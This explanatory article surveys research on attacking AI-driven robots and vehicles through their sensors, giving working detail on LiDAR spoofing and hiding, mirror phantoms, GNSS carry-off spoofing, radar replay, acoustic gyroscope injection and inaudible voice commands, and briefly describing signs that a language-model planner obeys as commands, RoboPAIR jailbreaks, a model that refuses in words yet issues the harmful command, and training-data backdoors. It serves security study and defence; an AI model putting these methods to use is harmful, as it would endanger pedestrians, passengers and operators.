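# Attacks on AI systems through sensors, edge devices and network links

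## What is a peripheral attack surface, and what does AI change about it?

A program that steers a car or answers a spoken request connects to the world only through the parts attached to its computer, such as cameras, microphones, radios, ports and plug-in accelerators. Engineers call these parts peripherals. Each one carries something into or out of the machine and gives an attacker a place to try to interfere. Together, these places make up the system's peripheral attack surface. Research on it draws on computer security, the engineering of cyber-physical systems (machines in which software controls a physical process, such as drones and power plants) and, more recently, the study of how machine-learning models fail under attack.

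The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) security glossary gives the usual definition of an *attack surface*, which is every point on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. The definition doesn't require a network connection. A robot's camera is part of its attack surface even when all the robot's radios are off, because anyone nearby can control what light enters the lens.

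A trust boundary is a line between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of confidence. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, a guide for software developers, recommends drawing these lines on a diagram of how data move between components. A component is said to trust an input when it acts on it without checking the source. A bank's login page is a familiar trust boundary. A camera lens is also one, because anybody can shine a light into it and the software treats the resulting image as an accurate view of the street.

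A threat model sets out who might attack, from where, by what means and for what purpose, and which defences are in place. Souppaya and Scarfone (2016), in *Guide to Data-Centric System Threat Modeling*, a NIST draft, treat threat modelling as a form of risk assessment that covers both attack and defence. Calling a system "secure" means little without a threat model, because encryption that stops an eavesdropper doesn't protect a sensor from a laser attack.

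*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on robots that run on large models, uses "attack surface" more narrowly, to mean the first boundary that an attacker breaks. It records the method, the path along which the damage spreads and the final effect separately. Classifying attacks only by outcome would group together attacks that need different remedies. For example, a robot might roll into the road because someone dazzled its camera or because someone put up a printed sign with an order on it. Dazzling the camera makes the image false, so the remedy is sturdier perception. The image of the sign is accurate, so the remedy in that case is to limit what a sign may command.

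### Where attackers stand and what they want

A remote attacker targets the maker's cloud service or the owner's account over the internet. An adjacent attacker is within radio range or on the same local network but cannot touch the device. An attacker in line of sight needs no network, only a clear path for light, sound or radio waves to reach a sensor. An attacker with physical access can open the case, plug something in or swap a part.

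These positions differ a little from the ones in the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the software industry uses to rate flaws. OpenSSF's *Adjacent Attacker* (2024), a glossary entry from the Open Source Security Foundation, gives the CVSS list as network, adjacent, local and physical. An adjacent attacker there must share a network with the target. CERT/CC's *CVSS v4 Equivalence Set EQ1* reserves the physical category for people who touch or manipulate the system. Someone who points a laser at a camera from across the road does neither, so the standard scheme has no obvious place for many sensor attacks. (Its "local" attacker already has some access to the software, or tricks a user into opening a file. That is a stage in an attack more than a place to stand.)

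An attacker's position doesn't determine how much they know about the system. Liu and colleagues distinguish three levels of knowledge: some attackers can only try inputs and watch the results, some know part of the design, and some have the model's internal parameters. Attackers can easily learn more about a commercial product. *On the Cyber-Physical Security of Commercial Indoor Delivery Robot Systems* (Alshammari, Luo and Chen, 2024) assumes that an attacker can buy or rent the same robot and take its software apart at leisure.

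Attackers want to cause false behaviour, steal information or stop a service. Security engineers call these breaches of integrity, confidentiality and availability, and *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, sorts eleven kinds of attack on AI by the same three categories. For an indoor delivery robot, Alshammari and colleagues list a changed destination or a collision with a person as breaches of integrity, the theft of a building's floor plan as a breach of confidentiality, and a delivery that never happens as a breach of availability. The entry point does not determine the aim. For example, the survey *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called FreezeVLA, in which researchers computed images that made a robot's model output its "stop" signal. The robot kept processing what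 was in front of it but did not move, so an attack through the camera caused a loss of service.

### From sensing to action

*SoK* (Bulusu, 2025), a survey of resilience in cyber-physical systems, models the loop that such machines run many times a second. At step k the machine has a true state xₖ (its position, speed, load and so on). Its sensors produce a reading yₖ = h(xₖ, vₖ), where vₖ is measurement error. An estimator combines past readings and commands into a best guess of the state, x̂ₖ. The controller then picks a command uₖ = π(x̂ₖ, rₖ), where rₖ is the goal, and the state becomes xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ), where wₖ stands for wind, bumps and other disturbances.

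The controller computes its command from the estimate x̂ₖ, not the true state xₖ, so an attacker who shifts the sensor reading yₖ can move the machine while its software runs as written. An attacker can also delay a correct reading, so that the controller acts on an earlier state. Bulusu notes that attackers have made false readings statistically resemble the noise an estimator expects, which defeats a simple filter.

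Ma and colleagues divide the middle of this loop into layers for machines with learned components. The perception layer turns readings into a representation of the surroundings. A decision layer, which may be a language model, combines that representation with instructions to set a goal, and a planning and control layer turns the goal into motion. Some recent systems, called vision-language-action models, go from images and instructions to motor commands inside a single network. Liu and colleagues point out that such a network may not expose a list of objects or a written plan, which leaves fewer points where a safety check can be applied.

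Errors can also compound, because the system's actions affect what it senses next. A slightly wrong image leads to a slightly wrong movement, which changes the camera's viewpoint for the next image.

### What a delivery robot takes on trust

A robot that carries restaurant meals along the pavement to customers might have a camera, a LiDAR (which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses), a microphone, a receiver for GNSS (satellite navigation, such as GPS), an IMU (which measures acceleration and rotation), Bluetooth, Wi-Fi and a connection to a large model in the maker's cloud. Similar robots are already in use. *Robust Route Planning for Sidewalk Delivery Robots* (2025) mentions the fleet that Serve Robotics has expanded in several US cities through Uber Eats and DoorDash. Alshammari and colleagues found 40 commercial models of indoor robots, from 14 companies, in hospitals, hotels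 and restaurants. They used datasheets, manuals and videos to work out a common design, which has links to lifts, phone apps and, in 30 per cent of the models, the vendor's cloud.

| Part | What it supplies | What the robot takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Images of people, kerbs, lights and signs | The light came from the scene, and words in the scene are only scenery |
| LiDAR | Distances to obstacles | A returning pulse is a reflection of the pulse that the sensor sent |
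| Microphone | Speech and warning sounds | The recorded signal was a sound in the air, from someone entitled to give orders |
| GNSS receiver | Position and time | The signals came from satellites |
| IMU | Acceleration and rotation | The sensing element moved because the robot moved |
| Bluetooth | First set-up and nearby control | The phone at the other end belongs to the owner |
| Wi-Fi | Messages and updates | The access point is genuine and other devices on the network are harmless |
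| Cloud model | Interpretation and plans | The answer came from the maker's server, unaltered and in time |

The last three rows concern identity, which cryptography can verify by having a phone or a server prove that it holds a secret key. The robot can't authenticate sunlight reflected off a wall this way, because the light carries no signature. It can instead compare the camera data with the LiDAR data, or check whether an object moved in a physically plausible way.

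### What AI changes

Sensors accepted unverified signals before machine learning existed, and a false satellite signal can mislead an ordinary navigation unit just as well. But more now depends on sensors. Ma and colleagues contrast today's systems with the industrial arms of the 1980s and 1990s, which followed fixed trajectories under hand-written rules. A pavement robot instead decides where to go from raw signals, using perception software that learned its categories from examples and can misclassify an input unlike them with high confidence. In *From bits to atoms*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trace an attack in which a laser pulse enters a sensor, perception software reports an object that does not exist, and the vehicle brakes hard. Of the 58 attack records that Liu and colleagues collected, 29 involve sensors and perception, the same number as involve the interfaces that turn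 a model's output into action. Liu and colleagues add that such counts measure what researchers study, which may have little to do with what attackers do.

Language models introduce a new problem because a robot that uses one as its planner may obey a sign saying "turn back", which a conventional robot would only have recorded as an image. Liu and colleagues call this a failure of semantic authority, in which the system treats text in its surroundings as a command. The camera and the text recognition both work correctly, so a better camera would not fix the problem.

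Many large models are also too big for a small robot's own computer, so the maker runs them on a server and sends updates over the air. Bulusu observes that trust boundaries shift when part of the decision-making moves to a remote server or when firmware changes in the field, and that both changes make verification harder. In another case that Feng and colleagues trace, the attack starts far from the device, when someone slips a bad example into the training data. The trained model then carries a hidden fault that a particular scene triggers long afterwards.

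Attackers' goals have also widened. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, describes a shift from the traditional goals of breaking in and gaining privileges towards manipulating a model's outputs by slowing it down, flooding its users with false alarms or lowering its accuracy. An attacker with these goals may not need full control of the machine.

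### What AI leaves as it was

Many of the security flaws in these machines could also occur in a home router. In *Beyond Model Jailbreak*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) audited the Unitree Go2, a commercially available four-legged robot that includes a conversational language model. They reported ten vulnerabilities, including encryption keys built into the software, a remote-login password that never changes, missing checks on the identity of servers, and a port that let them copy and alter the firmware. They also found that the language model's safety rules worked in some languages and failed in others, but concluded that the dominant risks came from the system around the model. They claim that the robot's faults are typical of the industry, but a single audit can't establish that, especially as they chose this product partly because it is cheap and open enough to study.

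The delivery robots offer some support. Alshammari and colleagues examined the software of one commercial model and found that its app had no protection against tampering, which let them rewrite the interface. They also found that a careless backup setting exposed stored data, which could include maps and delivery schedules. Neither flaw involved machine learning. Smith and Ingram argue more generally that when attackers already have access to an AI system's computers, ordinary intrusions are often more practical than the mathematically optimised inputs common in the academic literature. Their argument does not cover someone on the pavement with a printed sign, who has no such access and does not need it.

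### Where the weakness lies

Ma and colleagues ask what actually breaks the security of these machines, and set two established answers against one of their own.

One view is that the model itself is the problem. Language models do not strictly separate their operator's rules from the other text they process, and in a robot that text can lead to movement. Ma and colleagues review two results that support this view. RoboPAIR automatically searches for prompts that make a robot do something harmful, and it uses a checker to keep only outputs the robot could execute. The BadRobot study found that a model can refuse a harmful request in words and still issue the command that carries it out, so safety training for conversation guarantees little about how a robot will move.

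Others locate the attack surface in the cyber-physical system, and they can point to attacks that involve no language model. Counterfeit satellite signals draw drones off course. Sound can make a gyroscope report rotation that never happened. A car's internal network may accept steering or braking commands from any sender that reaches it. More careful model alignment would not have prevented any of these attacks, and the Go2 audit supports the same conclusion.

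Ma and colleagues argue that a large class of failures belongs to neither camp and comes from the way the layers fit together. In their formal sketch, a language model chooses the goal that scores best on its measure, a planner chooses the most efficient path to that goal, and a controller chooses the commands that follow the path most closely. Even if each choice is the best available by its own standard, the result can hurt someone, because information is lost between layers. The planner receives the goal without the reasons behind it, and the controller receives only the path. "Quickly grasp a fragile glass" is a sensible instruction, but it may require more acceleration than friction can hold. A push that is harmless in the middle of a table is dangerous at the edge. Small errors grow from layer to layer because perception outputs rarely include their uncertainty, and steps that are safe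 individually can be unsafe in combination.

This is a persuasive account of how damage spreads, but an incomplete account of security. The glass can slip without an attack, and some of the evidence that Ma and colleagues cite comes from tests in which planners produced hazardous plans without an adversary. Feng and colleagues partly answer this objection by arguing that a hostile laser pulse and an unlucky reflection can cause the same misperception, so a machine that cannot contain the accident cannot contain the attack either. The agreement between these works should not be given too much weight, because Yue Zhang of Shandong University is an author of the Go2 audit and both surveys. Answering Ma and colleagues' question would also require a count of real failures by cause, which they do not provide.

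The dispute also shrinks if we separate how an attacker gets in from how the harm spreads, as Liu and colleagues recommend. If someone nearby logs in to the delivery robot with a factory password and drives it off, the entry point was an ordinary flaw that a new password fixes. If someone forges a LiDAR echo, no password helps, and whether the robot slows down, swerves or stops in traffic depends on how the perception system passes uncertainty to the planner. Ma and colleagues' argument is strongest here. If someone holds up a sign, the outcome depends on how the model handles text. A maker who could afford only one repair should probably start with the passwords, since that repair is cheap and the attack it prevents takes little skill, though the camera and the LiDAR would remain as exposed as before.

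## How can a false physical signal get in through a sensor?

A sensor turns light, pressure or movement into a small voltage, which a converter then turns into numbers. In *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses*, Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2019) trace a family of attacks to the first step, which happens before any cryptography can be applied.

### In-band and out-of-band signals

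An in-band attack uses the kind of signal that the sensor is designed to measure. *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021) gives the example of a bright LED that blinds a light sensor. An out-of-band attack uses another kind of signal, or the same kind outside the intended frequencies, and relies on it leaking into the sensor's parts or wiring. Radio waves beamed at a thermometer's wires, for example, can change the reading without changing the temperature, whereas a flame held to the thermometer heats it, and the resulting reading is correct. In one experiment that Giechaskiel and Rasmussen describe, radio interference from behind a thick wall raised an infant incubator's skin temperature reading by 3.4°C, or lowered it by 4.5°C.

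An out-of-band signal usually enters a sensor through a wire that acts as an unintended aerial or a tiny mechanical part that vibrates in response to sound. The signal is hard to pass off as a measurement because it normally oscillates far faster than anything the sensor should report. Attackers can get around this by exploiting two common imperfections. Amplifiers slightly distort strong signals, which adds slow components that the original signal lacked. Converters sample only so many times a second, and a fast oscillation sampled too slowly looks like a slow one.

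Makers can often block an out-of-band signal with shielding or a better filter, but they cannot block in-band light this way, because a cover that kept it out of a camera would also block the view.

### LiDAR

A LiDAR converts the delay of each reflected infrared pulse into a distance:

distance = speed of light × delay / 2

A LiDAR sensor measures distance by timing a light pulse's trip to an object and back. A basic LiDAR accepts any strong enough pulse of the right wavelength as an echo. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a pulse that arrives 100 nanoseconds late adds 30 metres to the apparent round trip and makes the object appear 15 metres too far away. The sensor repeats this measurement in thousands of directions to build a point cloud, a three-dimensional map of dots that perception software searches for cars and people.

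An attacker can add false points to a lidar's point cloud by firing a laser at the sensor. The delay of each false pulse sets the point's distance, and the moment it arrives in the sensor's rotation sets the point's direction. Early lidars fire in a fixed, repeating pattern, so the attacker can also fire before the next expected pulse and place a point closer to the sensor than the attacker's laser is. *You Can't See Me* (Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2022) describes how earlier researchers injected up to 200 false points and arranged them so that perception software reported an obstacle just ahead.

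Cao and colleagues instead hid real objects from driving software by exploiting two reasonable design choices. The LiDAR they tested keeps only the strongest return in each direction, and driving software discards any point very close to the sensor. They fired strong pulses timed to appear inside that discarded zone, so the sensor kept the false pulse in place of the echo from a pedestrian, and the software then discarded it. The attack covered up to 45 degrees of the view, which at 10 metres hides a strip about 7.7 metres wide, or roughly two traffic lanes (the width is 2d × sin(θ/2) for angle θ and distance d). With a device that tracked a car driving at 5 km/h, they removed 90 per cent of an obstacle's points with a success rate of 92.7 per cent.

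By then makers had begun to change the sensors. *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024) dates the first generation to 2016 and 2017 and the new one to 2019 onwards. Many newer models vary the timing of their pulses at random so that an attacker can't predict the next one, and some give their pulses a recognisable pattern, called a fingerprint. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New Gen* (2024) measured attacks on nine popular LiDARs from both generations. According to IoT World Today's *Self-Driving Tech Vulnerable to Attack, Study Finds*, the new features worked well against fake objects, but lasers could still hide real objects from both old and new sensors.

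An attacker can hide an object from a LiDAR without synchronising with it. In high-frequency removal, the attacker fires pulses much faster than the LiDAR does, so that almost every measurement picks up several false returns. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes the resulting point cloud as nearly random noise, in which true points can't be separated from false ones using the points alone. Random timing and fingerprints were originally meant to stop LiDARs on neighbouring cars from disturbing one another, which is a much easier problem. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) notes that adaptive attacks have since defeated fingerprints based on timing alone. The new chip it presents also varies the strength of the pulses, and protected 73 per cent of the point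 cloud.

According to *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026), laser attacks need precise aim, tight synchronisation with the scan and continuous contact with the sensor, all of which are hard to maintain against a moving vehicle. Flooding the sensor removes the need for synchronisation, but it abruptly changes the density of points, which software can detect. Aiming has improved enough for a test on a car at 60 km/h. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) used injected points to corrupt a machine's estimate of its own position.

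#### Mirrors

A mirror can produce similar effects with the LiDAR's own light. Suppose that a pulse hits a flat mirror, bounces to a wall and returns by the same path. The sensor assumes that the pulse travelled in a straight line, so it reports an object in the direction of the mirror at

apparent distance = distance from sensor to mirror + distance from mirror to wall

If a mirror is 6 metres from the sensor and a wall is 4 metres from the mirror, a phantom wall appears 10 metres from the sensor, behind the mirror, where a person would see the wall's reflection.

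In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) used mirrors to make a car running Autoware, an open-source driving system, detect an object that wasn't there. They put mirror tiles at the edge of a junction and drove towards them at 8 km/h from about 20 metres away. With two tiles, the software reported an unknown object. With four, it reported a car with 65 per cent confidence, and with six its confidence rose to 74 per cent. The angle of the mirrors determined when the phantom appeared. At the shallowest of three angles, it appeared suddenly when the test car was only a few metres away, and at the steepest it appeared well before the turn.

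A mirror measuring 60 by 40 centimetres also hid a traffic cone that stood behind it, 4 metres in front of a parked car. The cone disappeared from the lidar point cloud at all four angles tested. A sheet of plywood in the same place would also have hidden the cone, but the plywood itself would have appeared as an obstacle. The mirror reflected the pulses to the ground, and Autoware marked the spot as free road.

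#### PhantomLiDAR

In *PhantomLiDAR*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2024) directed radio-frequency interference at five commercial LiDARs. The interference bypassed the optics and was picked up by the internal wiring. The researchers found four effects, which depended on the circuit and the signal.

The mildest effect was an error of up to 10 centimetres in the measured distances. The sensor times each echo by its peak, and interference in the receiving circuit shifted that peak slightly. Errors of this size did little harm when Jin and colleagues added them to a standard driving dataset, with five detection models keeping more than 92 per cent of their usual precision.

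Stronger interference made points vanish for two different reasons, which Jin and colleagues told apart by slowly reducing the power. At some frequencies the points came back gradually, as expected if the interference had been overwhelming the receiver. At others they came back all at once. In those cases the interference had reached the small sensors that monitor the LiDAR's own condition. The internal temperature reading, normally about 40°C, swung between −200°C and 150°C, so the LiDAR appeared to be faulty and treated its data as invalid.

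The same safety mechanism explains the third effect, in which the LiDAR shuts down. Interference with the part that tracks the spinning motor made the recorded speed fall from 600 to 19 revolutions a minute, and the LiDAR turned off until someone restarted it, even though the attack had ended. Jin and colleagues caused this shutdown on two of the five models, both older designs.

The researchers also shaped the interference to imitate echoes and injected more than 16,000 false points into one LiDAR model, over five times the most reported for a laser attack on that sensor. They could also arrange false points in the shape of a pedestrian. Random timing and coded pulses protected the sensors only partially, because all five LiDARs lost points, although only two lost the whole point cloud.

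In the moving tests, a car carrying one of those two fully erasable models drove at under 10 km/h. When the car turned past a stationary attacker within 4 metres, the detector missed the target in 167 of 200 frames (83.5 per cent). When the attacker followed in another car, the detector missed it in 436 of 500 frames (87.2 per cent). Each set of frames came from only five runs, so these figures are better evidence of how steadily the attack held during a run than of how often a new attempt would succeed. Jin and colleagues did not test a commercial self-driving car.

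| Way into a LiDAR | Range shown | Aim | Knowledge of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser pulses | 10 metres for Cao and colleagues; more than 30 metres in later work, according to Jin and colleagues | Precise, and held on the sensor throughout | The LiDAR model and, for the attack by Cao and colleagues, the family of driving software |
| Mirrors | A few metres to about 20 metres from the car for Yahia and colleagues | Position and angle chosen before the car arrives | The likely route and the usual height of the sensor |
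| Radio-frequency interference | 5.5 metres to hide a parked car; 50 centimetres or less to shut the sensor down | Loose: up to 35 degrees off to the side at 1 metre | The LiDAR model, and preferably a similar unit to practise on |

### Satellite navigation

A GNSS receiver only listens. Each satellite broadcasts its position and the time, and the receiver multiplies the travel time by the speed of light to find how far away the satellite is. Its own clock is slightly wrong, so each measurement contains the same error:

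measured range to satellite i = true distance to satellite i + speed of light × clock error

The receiver needs at least four satellites because it must solve for three coordinates and its clock error. A delay of 100 nanoseconds adds 30 metres to the measured distance, twice the error it causes in a LiDAR, because the satellite signal travels only one way.

The navigation satellites are about 20,000 kilometres away, and their signals arrive weaker than the electronic noise in the receiver. A low-power transmitter nearby can drown them out. An attacker can jam the signals this way without aiming carefully or knowing anything about the target beyond the published frequencies. The jammer's range depends mainly on its power and a clear path to the receiver. A jammed receiver can no longer determine its position, but it does detect the failure.

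Spoofing is harder because the attacker has to change the delays of the satellite signals relative to one another, so that they match those at the false location. In the equation, delaying every signal equally changes only the receiver's estimate of its clock error, not its position. The receiver's time will then be wrong, which can matter in itself.

A sudden jump in the calculated position would also look suspicious, so attackers avoid it with a technique called "carry-off", described in *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, a survey of 121 papers by Zhang, Luo and colleagues. The attacker first transmits copies that match the real signals in frequency, phase and timing, so that the receiver's position doesn't change. The attacker then raises the power until the receiver follows the copies, and slowly shifts their timing. The calculated position drifts away while the receiver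 shows an unbroken fix.

The structure of open civilian GNSS signals is public, so the attacker's main difficulty is learning where the target is and how it is moving. Zhang, Luo and colleagues judge that noise and partial knowledge of the receiver often limit precision to within metres, and that vehicles which compare GNSS with other sensors are harder to mislead. Range is less of an obstacle than it is for a laser, as reports of interference affecting aircraft and ships show.

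False GNSS positions can also corrupt LiDAR data. A LiDAR takes time to complete a sweep, and some systems use GNSS to correct for how far the car moves during that time. A false GNSS track therefore distorts the point cloud. Zhang, Luo and colleagues doubt that the published version of this attack would work in practice, because the attacker needs the victim's LiDAR data to plan it.

### Radar

Radar measures distance by timing radio echoes. In the basic attack, described in *Cyber Security of Sensor Systems for State Sequence Estimation* (Fang, Blum and colleagues, 2025), an attacker receives the radar's signal, stores it and replays it after an extra delay τ. This increases the reported distance by the speed of light × τ / 2, so the attacker controls the increase by choosing τ. A simple replay can only make the false object appear farther from the radar than the attacker, because the attacker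 can't replay a signal before receiving it. Making the object appear closer requires predicting the radar's next transmission.

Most car radars transmit chirps, in which the frequency climbs steadily. By the time an echo returns, the radar is transmitting at a higher frequency, and the gap between the two reveals the delay:

distance = speed of light × frequency gap / (2 × slope of the chirp)

An attacker can therefore move a false object by slightly changing the frequency of the replay, without changing its timing. How far the object moves depends on the slope, so the attacker has to know the slope. Zhang, Luo and colleagues report that some attacks require the attacker to know it from the start, while in others the attacker estimates the slope and timing by listening to the radar for a few frames.

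To hide a real object, an attacker must saturate the radar's receiver. The attacker's signal has an advantage over the true echo because it makes the trip only once. Its power falls with the square of distance, while the echo spreads out on the way there and again on the way back, so its power falls with the fourth power of distance. Doubling the distance therefore cuts the attacker's signal to a quarter of its power and the echo to a sixteenth. The attacker still has to be within the radar's field of view and reasonably close. Shifting the apparent angle of an object requires much finer control of direction, and making an object seem to move requires an uninterrupted series of false signals. Researchers have also built passive tags from specially patterned materials that create or hide radar targets without transmitting anything.

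### Motion sensors

The gyroscope in a drone or phone contains a microscopic vibrating structure. Turning the device pushes this vibrating structure slightly sideways, and the chip measures the push. An accelerometer measures how far a small mass shifts on its springs. Each sensor has a resonant frequency at which even a weak vibration builds up, just as small, well-timed pushes drive a swing. Sound at that frequency moves the parts, so the sensor registers a movement the device never made.

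A high-frequency sound can produce a false reading that changes slowly. If a converter samples a 20,010 Hz tone 1,000 times a second, the tone completes 20.01 cycles between samples. The samples can't show the 20 whole cycles, so the signal seems to advance by only a hundredth of a cycle each time. After 100 samples, or a tenth of a second, it seems to have completed one cycle, so the tone appears as a 10 Hz oscillation. Engineers call this aliasing. In general, a tone at k × (sampling rate) + δ, where k is a whole number, appears at δ. If δ is zero, the result looks like a steady push in one direction.

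Giechaskiel and Rasmussen describe how researchers learned to use this. In 2015, Son and colleagues aimed a single tone at drones' gyroscopes from 10 centimetres away. The gyroscopes registered a false rotation that swung back and forth, which disturbed the drones' flight but couldn't steer them. Tu and colleagues later found two ways to make the false rotation build up in one direction. They could turn the sound down whenever it pushed the wrong way, or double the effect by changing the frequency at the right moment so that both halves of the swing pushed the same way. They controlled gyroscopes in phones, scooters and virtual-reality headsets from up to 7.8 metres away, sometimes for minutes. The sound reached 135 decibels, about the level of a jet engine at close range.

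Accelerometers were harder to control for long. Trippel and colleagues made one accelerometer's readings spell out words and used another to drive a toy car, but mostly from 10 centimetres away and often for only a second or two. Control was brief because small drifts in the sampling rate change the alias frequency. If the sampling rate in the example drifts by one part in 100,000, the alias shifts by 20 times that drift, or 0.2 Hz. A false acceleration that should have been constant then reverses direction every two and a half seconds.

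An attacker must know the exact sensor, since resonant frequencies differ between models and sometimes between the axes of one chip, and must closely follow its sampling clock. A filter in front of the converter should remove such tones, and Trippel and colleagues blamed amplifiers and filters that let them through. Khazaaleh and colleagues found a cause in gyroscopes that is harder to fix, where a slight misalignment between the driving and sensing directions mixes the false vibration into the measurement before it reaches any filter. Zhang, Luo and colleagues still rate these attacks as difficult outside the laboratory, because they need close range and exact alignment and are affected by mounting, casing and background noise. The same limits apply to electromagnetic interference that enters through an IMU's wiring.

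### Microphones

A microphone ought to produce a voltage proportional to the sound pressure, but real ones add a small term proportional to its square. If the incoming pressure is v, the output is roughly

output = a₁v + a₂v²

where a₂ is much smaller than a₁. Suppose that m(t) is recorded speech, and that an attacker uses it to vary the strength of an ultrasonic tone:

v(t) = [1 + m(t)] × cos(ωt)

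Nobody nearby hears anything, because all the energy is above the range of human hearing. Since cos²(ωt) = ½ + ½cos(2ωt), the squared term becomes

a₂v² = a₂[½ + m(t) + ½m(t)²] + a component at twice the ultrasonic frequency

A filter in the microphone's circuit removes the original tone and the component at twice its frequency. This leaves a constant, a little distortion and the speech signal m(t), which is now in the audible band, so the recording contains speech that was inaudible in the room.

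DolphinAttack, a 2017 demonstration, used this effect to send speech to Siri, Alexa and other assistants from 1.7 metres away, and later work by the same team reached 19.8 metres. Extra power extends the range only up to a point, because air and loudspeakers also have a squared term that eventually makes the speech audible to people. Roy and colleagues reached 7.6 metres by dividing the speech between several loudspeakers so that no single one made it audible. The attacker has to point the loudspeakers at the device and know which assistant is listening, but needs no access to the device's software.

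An attacker can also use light instead of ultrasound. A laser whose brightness follows m(t), shone into a microphone's opening, warms the diaphragm and the air next to it in step with the speech. They expand and contract, which moves the diaphragm much as sound would. Light that reaches the amplifier chip can also generate a current directly. Sugawara and colleagues showed in 2020 that this works from as far as 110 metres, even through a window. The attack requires precise aim at that range, because the opening is only about a millimetre wide. The attacker also needs a clear view and must know where on the device the opening is.

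Radio waves can also carry false speech into a device. A headphone cable acts as the aerial, and the squared term in the amplifier's response recovers the speech. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen report that one such attack on smartphones needed five times as much power at 4 metres as at 2. The researchers behind that attack achieved a longer range through the mains supply, where a charging phone picked up speech injected up to 10 metres away on the power line.

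### Cameras

Dazzling is the simplest attack on a camera. Each pixel can collect only so much light, and once it is full it reads as white regardless of the scene. The attacker needs a line of sight and a beam that stays on the lens, but hardly any knowledge of the camera. Invisible light would be stealthier, but early attempts worked poorly. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen describe ultraviolet and infrared lasers that affected cameras from up to 2 metres away, but only in the dark, and other researchers could not reproduce the effect with invisible lasers on other makes of camera. Later infrared attacks were more successful. Zhang, Luo and colleagues list some that produced false detections or made software misread a traffic signal, but add that laser, infrared and strong-light attacks all have aiming problems.

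A subtler attack exploits the order in which a camera takes its picture. Many cameras have a rolling shutter, which exposes the image one row after another. If a light on the lens flickers quickly, some rows record it on and others record it off, and the picture comes out striped although a person sees a steady glow. The number of rows in each pair of light and dark stripes is

rows per pair = flicker period / time between rows

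If a camera reads a row every 20 microseconds and the light flickers 500 times a second, each pair of bright and dark stripes covers 100 rows. A coloured light gives coloured stripes, and a red or green band across the image of a traffic light could change what the software reports. Placing the band there is difficult because the attacker has to know how fast the camera reads its rows and match the flicker to its frame rate, or the stripes will drift up or down the picture.

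Electromagnetic injection bypasses the lens and interferes with the camera's wiring. The charge in each pixel becomes a voltage that travels along a short conductor to the analogue-to-digital converter. This conductor can act as an unintended aerial, and the interference it picks up makes pixels brighter or darker than the scene. Jin and colleagues point out that the digital link between a sensor and its controller can also act as an aerial, in which case the interference damages the data after conversion. In a camera, this can cause missing or discoloured rows. The attacker has to know which frequencies the camera's wiring picks up and has to be close, since the signal weakens quickly with distance and any metal casing weakens it further.

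Sound can also blur a camera's image by disturbing the motion sensors that help steady the lens. A tone at the sensors' resonant frequency makes them register movement that isn't happening, and the stabiliser moves the lens to compensate. Zhang, Luo and colleagues describe a version of this attack by Zhu and colleagues that adds a printed patch. The patch has no effect on the detection software until the sound starts, so someone inspecting the scene in silence would find nothing wrong.

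## When does a deceived sensor make a vehicle or robot act dangerously?

A false point in a LiDAR scan does no harm until it changes how the machine moves. In a self-driving car, several programs process the scan first, and an attack can fail at any of them. The detector must register the false points as an object. Sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors into one estimate, must keep the object even when the camera shows an empty road. A tracker then links detections from one frame (one full set of readings) to the next, and usually drops an object that appears only once. A predictor extends each track a few seconds ahead, and a planner determines whether the predicted path calls for braking.

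Ground robots and drones have fewer processing steps between sensor and motors than self-driving cars. Zhang, Luo and colleagues list tracking and motion prediction among the functions that self-driving cars add to follow and anticipate traffic. Drones also rely heavily on the IMU to stay stable, through a control loop that can run 400 times a second, so a false rotation reading goes through little processing before it affects the motors.

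### The System Error Propagation Graph

To compare attacks across all these machines, Zhang, Luo and colleagues draw each one as a System Error Propagation Graph, a directed hypergraph G = (V, T) with nodes V and transitions T between them. A node represents an attack (a false laser pulse), an error inside the system (detecting a car that isn't there) or a physical consequence (hard braking). Each transition has a condition that must hold before the error can spread. The graph is a hypergraph because one transition can start from several nodes, for example when the camera and the LiDAR must both miss an object before the fused result does.

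Every node has the same six attributes:

| Attribute | What it records |
|---|---|
| Precision | How exactly the attacker controls the error |
| Continuity | Whether the error lasts for one frame, recurs in several or appears reliably in all of them |
| Intensity | How far the error exceeds ordinary sensor faults |
| Dynamic target | Whether the victim vehicle is moving |
| Dynamic impact | Whether the error changes over time, as a moving ghost car does |
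| Distance from impact to target | Whether the error is near enough to the vehicle to demand an immediate response |

An error normally passes its attributes to the next node, but some steps change them. An attack that works in fewer than 90 per cent of frames can't rate above medium for continuity. Tracking can raise that rating to high, because a tracker retains an object through a few missed frames. The tracker therefore fills the gaps in a false object that flickers, although it drops one that appears in only a single frame. Fusion passes an error on only if the deceived sensor dominates the combined result. A collision or sudden stop requires the vehicle to be moving and the error to be close to it.

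Zhang, Luo and colleagues illustrate the method with a laser attack that makes a LiDAR falsely report a car ahead. In one short route through the graph, the detector reports a nearby car, fusion accepts it and the planner brakes. But hard braking requires a close obstacle, and faking one within about 5 metres remains difficult against modern sensors and robust detectors.

A less direct attack starts with a false object at medium range, where it is easier to fake. The attacker keeps the object in view for many frames and makes it move, so the tracker builds up a history for it. From that history, the predictor projects a path that crosses the car's. The planner then brakes hard, although the false object has never been near the car.

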